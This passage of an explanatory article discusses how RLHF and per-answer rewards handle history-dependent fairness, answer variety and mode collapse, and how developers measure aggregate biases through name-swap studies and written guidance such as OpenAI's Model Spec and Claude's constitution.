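A developer with a perfect utility function over histories would still have to train a model on it. Each deployment gives only one score, however many conversations it contains, and the developer can't release a model a thousand times to collect more scores. Training would have to use simulated deployments, whose accuracy is limited by how realistic the simulated users are.

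Credit assignment, or working out which actions caused a good or bad score, is also harder. Mutti and colleagues show that an ordinary reward can express the finite-sample goal if each state contains the full history, but their reward is zero until the last step. The number of possible histories also grows exponentially with the length of the run. Santos and colleagues replace the history with a running record of how often each situation and action has occurred, weighted by time. Under this weighting, each history still has its own record, so there are just as many states. No run visits the same state twice, so a learner can't rely on having been in exactly the same position before.

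Santos and colleagues also prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. They turn a classic puzzle into a training objective. The puzzle is to decide whether any subset of a list of whole numbers adds up to a given target. The agent goes through the list and takes or leaves each number. Its penalty at the end is the squared difference between its total and the target, which is zero only if the agent has solved the puzzle. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, have a similar hardness result for agents that explore as evenly as possible.

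These are worst cases, and many goals are far easier. Balancing doctors only takes a running count, and the step-by-step reward described earlier gives feedback after every story. For their harder problems, Santos and colleagues used a planner that simulated possible futures 4,000 times before each move. Its average score was better than that of a policy optimised for the expected distribution in eight of nine small test settings, and tied in the ninth. The planner needs a simulator, which is easy to provide for a grid world but much harder for a chatbot's users.

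### Fairness that depends on history

A score at the end of a deployment can also miss unfairness along the way. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two countries sharing 80,000 vaccine doses over four months. Under one plan, country A gets all its 40,000 doses in the first two months and country B gets its 40,000 in the last two. Under the other, each country gets 10,000 a month. The final totals are equal, but people in country B wait longer for protection under the first plan.

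Alamdari and colleagues therefore distinguish four forms of fairness by when the assessment takes place:

- **Long-term:** once, at the end.
- **Periodic:** at regular intervals, such as every month.
- **Anytime:** after every step.
- **Bounded:** whenever some condition holds, such as the delivery of another million doses.

At each assessment, one function calculates how well each person has done so far and another combines these figures into a single fairness score. A third step combines the scores over time, for example by averaging them or taking the worst. This step can also hide whether advantages even out. If a plan favours A one month and B the next, one might say the two cancel out, but the monthly fairness scores don't record who was ahead.

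An agent cannot follow such a goal if it sees only the present, and the remedy is again to add memory to the state. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a fixed, finite memory is enough exactly when the figures for how well people have done take only finitely many values and a machine with finitely many internal states can keep track of them. A running total meets these conditions only over a limited period, and even then the memory may have to be large.

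They also propose FairQCM, a learning method that makes better use of memory. Suppose a server hands a doughnut to Ann when she has had three and Ben has had five. The rule for updating the counts is known, so the learner can also work out what the reward would have been with other counts, such as four for Ann or six for Ben, and get many training examples from one real event.

In the main experiment, a shop baked 100 doughnuts one at a time for five customers, each of whom was at the counter 80% of the time. The score was high only if no customer had received too few. FairQCM scored higher than the other learning methods, including one that stored the same counts but did not generate the extra examples, so its advantage came from those examples. In another experiment, a bank lent to four applicants in two groups over 40 steps. It tried to keep the number of loans to each group equal while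 making a 10% profit. FairQCM again did best on fairness, and every method reached the profit target. Both experiments ran on one ordinary computer and were far smaller than a chatbot deployment with millions of users.

A chatbot usually has access only to the current conversation, so someone would have to keep the counts outside the model and insert them into each prompt. With thousands of conversations under way at once, the counts would always be slightly out of date. Linking one person's chats to detect repeated harm also raises privacy questions, unlike counting fictional doctors.

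### Forgetting the past gradually

Perfect memory has drawbacks even where it is possible. Suppose Alice is the only person using a service for ten rounds, and then Bob joins. A system that equalises lifetime totals may give Bob everything until he catches up, which seems unfair to Alice, since her early benefits cost him nothing. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose to let old benefits fade:

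remembered total = *g* × previous remembered total + latest benefit

Here *g* lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only present benefits count, and at 1 past and present benefits count equally. At 0.9 a benefit loses half its weight in about 7 steps, and at 0.99 in about 69. When *g* is below 1, the discounted total cannot exceed the largest single benefit divided by (1 − *g*), which is 100 times that benefit when *g* is 0.99. This limit stays the same however long the system runs, whereas undiscounted totals keep growing.

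Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten recipients and two resources per step. Two recipients always benefited greatly from a resource, so a system that maximized only efficiency would keep choosing them. Each learner trained for a million steps in total, with episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps. Perfect memory worked well up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 it produced no more equality than having no memory. Learners with discounted memory still reached low inequality at 10,000 steps, and a *g* of 0.99 worked well for both fairness measures tested.

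Perfect memory may have failed partly for engineering reasons. Over 10,000 steps the totals can run into the thousands, and neural networks often learn poorly from inputs that keep growing. Storing only how far each person is ahead of the worst-off, as one of the methods in the doughnut experiment did, would keep the numbers small as long as the allocation stayed fairly even. Training was also fixed at a million steps, so the learners completed only 100 of the longest episodes.

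Discounting past outcomes also raises a moral problem, because it can hide harm that keeps falling on the same person. Kumar and Yeoh justify discounting partly by psychological research showing that people give less weight to distant events, but that research doesn't settle how people should weigh them. With *g* at 0.99, a failure 500 steps ago keeps less than 1% of its original weight. If a shopping assistant failed the same customer once every few months, the earlier failures would carry almost no weight by the time of the next one, unless the operator counted steps by that customer's own visits.

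## What does standard RLHF do to the variety of a model's answers?

A per-episode reward cannot make an even split the only best policy. Standard RLHF also subtracts the KL penalty, which is the only term in the objective that depends on how probable the model's answers are, so any protection the objective gives to variety must come from that penalty. A single number sets its strength, and at the values developers often choose, the penalty protects variety very little.

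### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, training maximises:

objective = expected reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. To calculate it, we take each answer the trained model might give, divide its probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference model, and take the logarithm. We then average these logarithms over the trained model's answers. The result is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. β (beta) sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

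In the doctor example, the expected reward is linear in *p*, but the KL divergence is curved. If the reference model writes about women half the time and every story earns the same score, the objective is highest at *p* = 0.5 and falls on either side. A mixture can therefore be the only optimal policy under RLHF.

The best policy has an exact formula:

probability of an answer ∝ its reference probability × exp(its reward / β)

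The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so we rescale the results to add up to 1. The formula holds because the objective, apart from a constant, equals −β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the distribution the formula describes. The objective is therefore highest when the two match. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as new evidence.

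Dividing the formula for answer A by the formula for answer B gives a comparison that is easier to use:

probability of A / probability of B = (reference probability of A / reference probability of B) × exp((reward of A − reward of B) / β)

The reward model described earlier gives stories about women 0.501 and stories about men 0.500. Without a penalty, the best policy writes only about women. With the penalty, if the reference model writes about women and men equally often, the best policy writes about women 50.2% of the time when β is 0.1 and 73% of the time when β is 0.001.

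Only the ratio of reward to β matters here. A β of 0.01 in one project can be a stronger penalty than 0.1 in another, if the second project's rewards are a hundred times larger. The formula also describes the best policy, which a real model may be unable to represent or may never reach in training.

### When 60% of people prefer one answer

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. RLHF reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the ratio of people who prefer A to people who prefer B equals exp(reward of A − reward of B). Here the ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, so A's reward is about 0.41 higher. In the formula for the best policy, this ratio is raised to the power of 1/β.

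The table shows how often the best policy gives answer A if A and B are the only possible answers:

| β | Reference model gives A 50% of the time | Reference model gives A 80% of the time | Reference model gives A 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 81% | 21% |
| 1 | 60% | 86% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99.6% | 94% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the reference model gives each answer equal probability, a β of 1 makes the model produce answers in exactly the proportions that people prefer them. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces the share of an answer that 40% of people prefer to about 2%.

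A stronger penalty does not restore the 60–40 split, because it pulls the model towards the reference model rather than towards people's preferences. In the last column, a β of about 0.23 would happen to give 60%, but the value needed varies by prompt. In the 80% column, no value of β gives 60%.

Matching people's preferences is not always desirable. If 60% of people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, the model should not be wrong 40% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, ask for a match only where no single answer is correct and the choice depends on opinion or taste. Their example is a restaurant chain that consults a model about adding a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. Its decision may depend on whether customers split 90–10 or 20–80, so a model that only ever names the favourite would mislead it. (A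 60–40 split can also mean different things, depending on whether people disagree with one another or are each unsure. A later section deals with annotators who disagree.)

### Preference collapse

In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the trained model almost completely ignores a minority preference. They trace this to the reference model. If the reference model almost never gives answer B, the best policy almost never gives it either, unless B's reward is much higher. This holds even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so better preference data would not solve the problem. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family does not solve it either.

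Xiao and colleagues tested whether reference models are this lopsided by sampling pairs of answers to the same prompts from two older open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and comparing the answers' probabilities. The reference model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much less extreme.

This is weaker evidence of lost opinions than it may seem. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one. Xiao and colleagues suggest length as a likely cause of the result. The comparison is also between two exact texts. A model can express the same opinion in a vast number of ways, so a tiny probability for one wording does not show that the opinion has disappeared.

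#### A penalty that matches preferences

Xiao and colleagues then looked for a penalty or bonus that would make the best policy match the reward model's preferences, with each answer's probability proportional to exp(reward). The condition for a maximum gives a differential equation, and its solution is a bonus equal to minus the logarithm of the answer's probability. The solution also allows extra terms, but these do not change the best policy. The average of the bonus over all answers is the policy's entropy, the measure of evenness introduced earlier.

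The bonus must have a weight of exactly 1. In the example above, it gives a 60–40 split regardless of the reference model, because the reference model no longer appears in the objective. An ordinary KL penalty gives the same objective when β is 1 and the reference model assigns equal probability to every possible text.

Most possible texts are gibberish, which a reward model trained on sensible answers may not score reliably. OPT-1.3B's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> texts of just ten tokens. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with the matching bonus, its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is from one token to the next, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Some of its answers did not read like natural language. The difference was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, which had a perplexity of 7.15 with the bonus and 5.48 after standard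 RLHF.

The practical version uses the bonus only for answers that are reasonably probable under the reference model, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. The evaluation measured how far the trained model's relative probabilities for two answers differed from the preferences implied by the reward model, with zero as a perfect match. The difference fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (about 29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (about 41%).

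In the same Llama-2-7B comparison, the method brought the two models' numbers closer together, but the measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the bonus is meant to reward entropy. The average answer also grew from 108 to 254 tokens. The experiment therefore does not show that users would see a wider range of answers.

### Full support is not variety

Many researchers regard the KL penalty as a safeguard against mode collapse. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which trains image generators, credits the penalty with mitigating collapse at β values of 0.01 and 0.02. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof. The formula for the best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a positive number, so if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the best policy does too. The paper concludes from this property, called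 full support, that the model cannot collapse onto one answer or a few.

The first step is correct, but the conclusion does not follow in practice. For the even reference model above, with 60% of people preferring A and a β of 0.01, the best policy has full support but gives answer A about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> times as often as answer B. A service that answered this prompt a billion times a day would give answer B about once in a million years, too rarely for its users to notice.

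GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. They call a policy varied only if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability, and they find two common situations in which the best policy does not meet this standard.

Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.001 as common. At that value, if two answers were equally probable before RLHF, the one that scores 0.1 higher becomes more than 10<sup>43</sup> times as probable as the other.

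Reward models may well give different scores to answers that people like equally. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests and compared them with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores tracked human ratings less well among answers of similar quality. Part of that drop is expected, because correlations tend to weaken when the items differ less. But even small errors in a reward model can cause trouble, because a low β magnifies them along with the real distinctions.

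**Equal rewards.** When a program checks the answers, every correct one usually earns 1 and every wrong one 0. The exponential term then cancels from the ratio of two correct answers' probabilities, so that ratio stays what it was in the reference model. If the reference model gives one correct solution a hundred times as often as another, so does the best policy, at every β. Lowering β makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't change the rare solution's share of the correct ones. Likewise, if the reference model writes about twice as many male doctors as female ones and the reward doesn't depend on gender, the best policy will too.

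When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with two good answers, a more familiar one with a reward of 0.75 and a less familiar one with a reward of 1.0. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at a β of about 0.132, and that the familiar answer is more likely above that value and the better answer below it. In their simulation, the switch happened between 0.15 and 0.10, as predicted. Because the two answers are equally common at only one value of β, raising or lowering it does not simply add or remove variety.

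Some developers swap the two models in the KL divergence because the "forward" version is reputed to cover many answers and the usual "reverse" version only one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition comes from models too simple to represent a distribution with several peaks. Either version can produce a varied or a narrow policy, depending on β, the rewards and the reference model. Neither raises the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one with the same reward.

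### How training can go further than its target

In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random starting points. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the original model already favoured.

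The formula does not fully explain this result. Both numbers earn the same reward, so the best policy keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extreme, the training process must have narrowed the answers further.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, describe a feedback loop that would do so. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The model learns from answers that it samples itself. A correct solution with a small early lead appears in more samples, so training reinforces it more often, and it appears in even more samples the next time. Meanwhile, a solution that has become rare hardly ever turns up, so training has almost no chance to bring it back. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure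 to the maximisation of expected reward itself. On this account the KL penalty only pushes back, and developers have to tune it carefully.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove a version of this for a simplified model that looks for routes through a network. If the model has already stopped making mistakes and training continues with a basic algorithm and no KL penalty, each further step leaves the model, on average, at least as far from an even spread over the correct moves as it was before. Variety can therefore keep falling after accuracy has reached 100%.

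Wang and colleagues also trained a very small language model to find routes between points in a 100-point network. Without a penalty, it reached full accuracy on its training problems but eventually found only one route between each pair of points. With a penalty, it kept several routes but made more mistakes on those problems. They argue that this trade-off may explain why other studies disagree about whether the penalty helps. The penalty keeps a model close to a reference model, so it preserves useful alternatives when the reference model is capable and errors when it is weak.

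*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies another reason for narrowing, which applies when a model cannot represent the ideal policy and training can only approximate it. Suppose one available policy gives varied answers, is right 98% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1 from the reference model. Another repeats a few safe answers, is right 99% of the time and has a KL divergence of 4. With a β of 0.01, the varied policy scores 0.97 and the repetitive one 0.95. With a β of 0.001, the repetitive policy scores higher, at 0.986 compared with 0.979. As β shrinks, any advantage in accuracy eventually outweighs any loss of variety. This is a qualitative prediction, and the paper does not estimate the size of the effect in real models.

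### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that models gave less diverse outputs after RLHF than after training on examples alone. Those models are several generations old, and more recent work has often examined finished chatbots instead.

The largest such study is *Artificial Hivemind*, the source of the earlier example of metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues selected about 26,000 requests that allow many good answers from real messages to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and describe 25 of those models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow plenty of randomness.

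To compare the answers, Jiang and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score close to 0. The main results were:

- **Within one model:** the average similarity between answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.
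- **Between models:** average similarities ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company even produced an identical nine-word motto for a social media page.
- **Unrelated requests:** randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, a way of choosing words that is meant to increase variety, but 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

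#### Two groups or one

In their re-examination, published in September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a language model label them. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers, the second group Jiang and colleagues named, in 13.6%. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the percentages overlap. In 2,150 answers from the original study, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%, behind thieves at 4.5%.

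The models still don't look varied after the description of two groups is corrected, because both sets of answers have one dominant metaphor and a long list of rare ones. Time was also an unusually favourable example for the original claim, because it was the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, as measured by the average similarity of one model's answers.

#### What similarity should we expect?

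Schaeffer and colleagues estimated how much similarity comes just from responding to the same request by comparing pairs of answers that did so with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on the method used to separate the ideas. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

This explains much, but not all, of the apparent sameness. The original study's pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The issue also persists in newer models, since the average similarity within one model was still 0.805 in the new data.

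A comparison with people is missing. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, and a group of human writers might use it very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot study with paid participants to find out, but did not use the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

#### Who can fix it

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the remedy. They quote the original paper as calling for solutions "at the model training level". They object that the failure of min-p sampling does not support this, because the human evaluations by min-p's own inventors show no gain in variety. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* makes the milder claim that better training is one part of a broader solution.

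Schaeffer and colleagues also tested five ways of rewording the request, including one that asked the model to act as a poet known for startling images. All five made the answers more varied by most measures based on embeddings. Under the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled, and they did not check whether the metaphors were good. Rewording changes the measurements, but it may not give users many more ideas.

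The dispute does not settle how RLHF affects variety, because both studies examined finished models, whose answers reflect the original training text, the imitation of examples and reinforcement learning together. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open. Separating these influences requires measuring models before and after a particular stage of training.

### Measurements before and after training

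GX-Chen and colleagues provide one such comparison for training with a reward model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot requests with two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, and tested it on creative questions:

| Measure of variety | Before training | After GRPO | After RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of word sequences | 0.413 | 0.497 | 0.514 |
| Variety of meaning (embeddings) | 0.220 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
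| Average number of distinct kinds of answer | 4.01 | 3.96 | 3.88 |

After training, the wording of the answers became more varied, but their meanings became about 12% less varied. The number of distinct kinds of answer fell slightly, well within the margin of error. For this small model, the loss of variety was modest, and a study that counted only word sequences would have found an increase instead.

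Training on verifiable rewards has reduced variety more clearly, partly because a program can identify different solutions exactly. In October 2026, d'Aliberti and colleagues introduced ModeBench, a set of problems with several correct solutions each. The problems involve colouring a network, reaching a target number by arithmetic, writing Python code, solving algebra problems and planning with limited ingredients. A program checks whether each answer is correct and identifies which solution it uses, so rewording a solution does not count as variety.

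Their main measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. A model that always repeats one solution scores 0, and one that divides its correct answers evenly between two solutions scores 0.5. Because the measure ignores wrong answers, a model cannot improve its score just by becoming more accurate.

Training Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on all five kinds of problem reduced variety in 14 of the 15 combinations. The largest drop was in Python. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with the algorithm that reduced this number most, it did so for only 22.

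Leading models repeat themselves even more. Across seven of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, 99.1% of answers were correct on the first three difficulty levels, but the average variety score was 0.232. The most varied model with fewer than two billion parameters scored 0.570, though it answered 27.3% of the problems correctly. d'Aliberti and colleagues could not test the leading models before their reinforcement learning, so they could not determine what caused the repetition.

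Asking a model the same question repeatedly adds little variety. On the harder colouring problems, every answer from GPT-5.6 Sol was correct, but eight attempts at the same problem produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings. On the Python problems, which have several hundred solutions on average, it found between one and four with 512 attempts per problem. Combining answers from two different models covered more solutions than either model alone, because different models tend to repeat different answers.

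How much variety matters depends on the task. Someone who needs one valid colouring loses nothing if the model always gives the same one. d'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge that the number of solutions does not measure their worth. Alternatives become useful when circumstances change, for example when the only plan calls for an ingredient that has run out.

D'Aliberti and colleagues also tested how well the KL penalty protects variety by repeating the training on their smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with different values of β. A stronger penalty preserved more solutions, but the model solved fewer problems. Averaged over three kinds of problem, the penalty did worse than a method that stores each solution the model discovers and keeps training on it (a later section covers ways to restore variety). The exceptions were Python and meal planning, where staying close to the reference model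 worked better because its answers were already varied enough.

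## How do AI developers handle problems that no single answer reveals?

Developers usually handle patterns across many answers by measuring a trained model's behaviour in aggregate, rather than by including those patterns in the reward. If they dislike the result, they can change the training data, the written guidance or the reward model, then measure again. OpenAI's study of first-person fairness, by Eloundou and colleagues, shows in detail how such a measurement works.

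### The same request under different names

"First-person" fairness concerns the person using the chatbot, whereas much research on fair algorithms concerns people a system judges, such as job applicants. ChatGPT can retain a user's name from an earlier conversation, and at the time of the study it had access to the name in about 15% of chats. Users can also enter their name in a profile called Custom Instructions.

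Eloundou and colleagues generated new answers to the first message of a real chat as if people with different names had sent it. They used only the first message because a different answer to it might have led the user to write something else next. Any difference between the new answers comes from the name or from chance, since a chatbot can answer the same request differently each time.

One user had asked for five projects for "ECE", and ChatGPT suggested either education projects or engineering projects. Giving education projects to a woman and engineering projects to a man fits a stereotype. But if the model chose between the two at random for everybody, a quarter of such pairs would fit the stereotype anyway, and another quarter would fit its reverse. The main measure therefore subtracts one from the other:

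net rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share of pairs that fit its reverse

For the random model, the net rate is zero. Suppose instead that women get education projects 70% of the time and men 40%. Then 42% of pairs fit the stereotype (0.7 × 0.6) and 12% fit the reverse (0.3 × 0.4), so the net rate is 30%. With only two kinds of answer, the net rate always equals the difference between the two groups' percentages, here 70 − 40. As with the hiring ratio, a per-episode reward could push this difference down but could not make it stop at zero.

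GPT-4o, a language model, rated the pairs without being told which answer had gone to which group. In an earlier version of the test, where it was told, it labeled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after the researchers swapped the groups. Eloundou and colleagues found that its ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings for gender. For comparisons with white-sounding names, the correlation was 0.75 for Asian-sounding names, 0.67 for Black-sounding names and 0.34 for Hispanic-sounding names, so the results on gender are the most reliable.

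### What the comparison found

A language model sorted about 11.4 million real requests, and 30% of them fitted one of 66 common tasks in nine domains, such as employment, education and travel. The researchers analysed 1.1 million distinct requests and tested six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, all now old.

On a random sample of English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. But rates varied a lot by task and were highest on open-ended ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2% when users asked for a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The overall rate alone would not have shown this variation. Eloundou and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in answer quality by gender or race.

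The rates also depended on how the chatbot learned the name. For GPT-4o mini, they were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from Custom Instructions. The message that introduces Custom Instructions tells the model that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may have helped keep the rates lower.

Some differences were too small for any user to notice. Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4o search for features that were more common in the answers to one group, using up to 20,000 requests per task. In pairs of stories by GPT-4o mini, the one written for a female-sounding name was more likely to have a main character with female pronouns, by 52.7% to 47.3%. GPT-4o's judgments about features like these agreed less with human judgments, and the researchers treat this part of the study as a proof of concept.

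#### Equal treatment is not balance

A net rate of zero means that answers do not depend on the user's name in a stereotyped way. It does not mean that the answers are balanced or varied. Suppose equal numbers of men and women ask for a story about a doctor:

| Model | Women doctors in stories for women | Women doctors in stories for men | Gap between users | Women doctors overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
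| Always writes about men | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0% |
| Tosses a coin for every story | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50% |
| Matches the doctor to the user | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 50% |

A developer who cares about both problems needs both tests, because swapping names would reveal nothing wrong with the first model and counting all the doctors would reveal nothing wrong with the third.

Swapping names also does not detect unfairness that depends on what people write. Eloundou and colleagues point out that groups differ in writing style and choice of topics, and their method holds both constant. It could not have detected the lower-quality help that Zhou and colleagues reported for less fluent writers, because that gap appears between messages worded differently. The name-swapping study also covered only English, two genders and four racial groups.

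### Why scoring single answers can still help

Eloundou and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning. They used 19 tasks, chosen because they showed bias and covered different domains. Harmful gender stereotypes fell in all 19 tasks, and the final models' biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller. Other fixes applied after the imitation stage may account for part of the reduction.

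This may seem surprising, since the standard reward scores single answers and no single answer reveals the bias. One of the study's examples suggests an explanation. Asked "What is 44:4" before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini told "Melissa" that this was a ratio of adults to infants, and told "Anthony" that it had to do with chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The final model told both of them that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

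When the best answer is the same for everyone, a reward for good answers narrows the gap between groups without ever comparing them. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 60% of the time for one name and 80% for another, which are odds of 1.5 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the reward makes those odds 100 times higher for both names, they become 150 to 1 and 400 to 1, or 99.3% and 99.8%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to less than half a point. The same concentration on high-reward answers that reduces a model's variety is useful in this case, because it leaves less room for answers to differ between users.

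The effect disappears if several answers are equally good, because equal rewards leave their proportions the same as in the reference model, so any gap between users remains. This is consistent with the finding that open-ended tasks had the most bias, but it cannot fully explain the results, because reinforcement learning also reduced stereotypes in stories. The reward may have favoured less stereotyped stories, or the models may have learned to disregard names irrelevant to the request.

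Scoring answers one at a time could even widen a gap, if people prefer answers that seem tailored to them. In the study, a user with an Asian-sounding name might be more likely to get a recommendation for an Asian restaurant. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge a case for personalising answers to benefit users, but note that a name is an unreliable guide to who somebody is. If such recommendations please slightly more users than they annoy, a reward based on average approval will encourage them.

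### Written guidance

Developers also publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a constitution. Microsoft published its own document in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

These documents influence training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target that the company trains models towards and evaluates them against. OpenAI issued a new version on October 29, 2026, and presented it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty, and two of its instructions concern how answers differ between users.

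According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's guidance on objectivity lets users and developers explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses that they would like to hear it. Otherwise, people with different politics would get different accounts of the same question. Each might find their own reasonable, and nobody would see the difference without comparing the accounts.

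The second is about what the model remembers. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the new rule that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". Users should also never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. A tester can't check this from the personalised answer alone, and would have to send the same request again without the stored information and compare the results. Eloundou and colleagues used this method for names.

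#### Testing models against the guidance

With its March 2026 article, OpenAI released a set of tests called Model Spec Evals. They cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples for each, and OpenAI reports how well its models comply with each section. This suits rules that a single answer can break, such as a ban on certain dangerous instructions. But the compliance rate averages separate judgments, so a model could pass every test and still tell every user the same story about a male doctor.

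OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec partly because real use includes unusual cases that appear only at scale. These cases are hard to find, but unlike the problems discussed here, the fault is visible in a single answer, so a per-episode reward can penalise it once somebody finds it.

In an earlier project, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank answers by how well they followed the Spec and asked people whether they agreed with the rankings. On average, they agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness and objectivity, while disagreements clustered around subjects such as political and sexual content. This is evidence that a model can apply the written principles to individual answers in ways many people accept. But people who agree that each of two answers is fair may never learn that one group of users always gets the first and another group always gets the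 second.

Testing political even-handedness requires comparing answers too. A tester can request essays for and against a policy and check whether the model argues both sides equally well. If one essay is strong and the other hesitant, the hesitant one may look like reasonable caution when read alone. A per-answer reward for quality can reduce this gap, as it did with the arithmetic question, if the people or models scoring the essays recognise good ones on both sides. If political bias affects the scores, training will reproduce the imbalance.

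Written principles can describe a pattern that a score for one answer cannot capture, but a model may not learn the pattern from them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that many of the spec's new examples have right answers that are too obvious to teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases.

### A thousand senders of the same message

Anthropic relies more on judgment than on rules. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, that rules are predictable but often fail to cover unforeseen situations, so they generally prefer to cultivate good values that a model can apply in context. The document plays a large part in training Claude. Anthropic expects to revise it and promises to report where Claude's behaviour departs from it, for example in the system cards that describe each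 model and its test results.

Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so Anthropic suggests that it picture the many people, say 1,000, who might send the same message, and look for the response that would be best across all of them. This is close to an aggregate goal. It makes Claude's decision more like a policy than a choice about one person, and close to a "policy" in the technical sense, because the same rule will apply to everyone who sends that message.

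Suppose the message asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Of 1,000 senders, 999 want to be safe, and each gains 1 unit of benefit from a clear answer. One wants to hurt somebody, and answering that person does 50 units of harm. Answering everyone gives a net benefit of 999 − 50 = 949, and refusing everyone gives 0, so Claude should answer. If the message instead asks for help with a dangerous pathogen, the one malicious sender could do a million units of harm. The total is then about minus one million, so Claude should refuse, even though the other 999 senders mean well.

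This reasoning changes which answer is best, and it is a real improvement on assuming that every sender is honest or that every sender is dangerous. Yet it remains an average:

score of an answer = average, over everyone who might send the message, of the answer's benefit or harm

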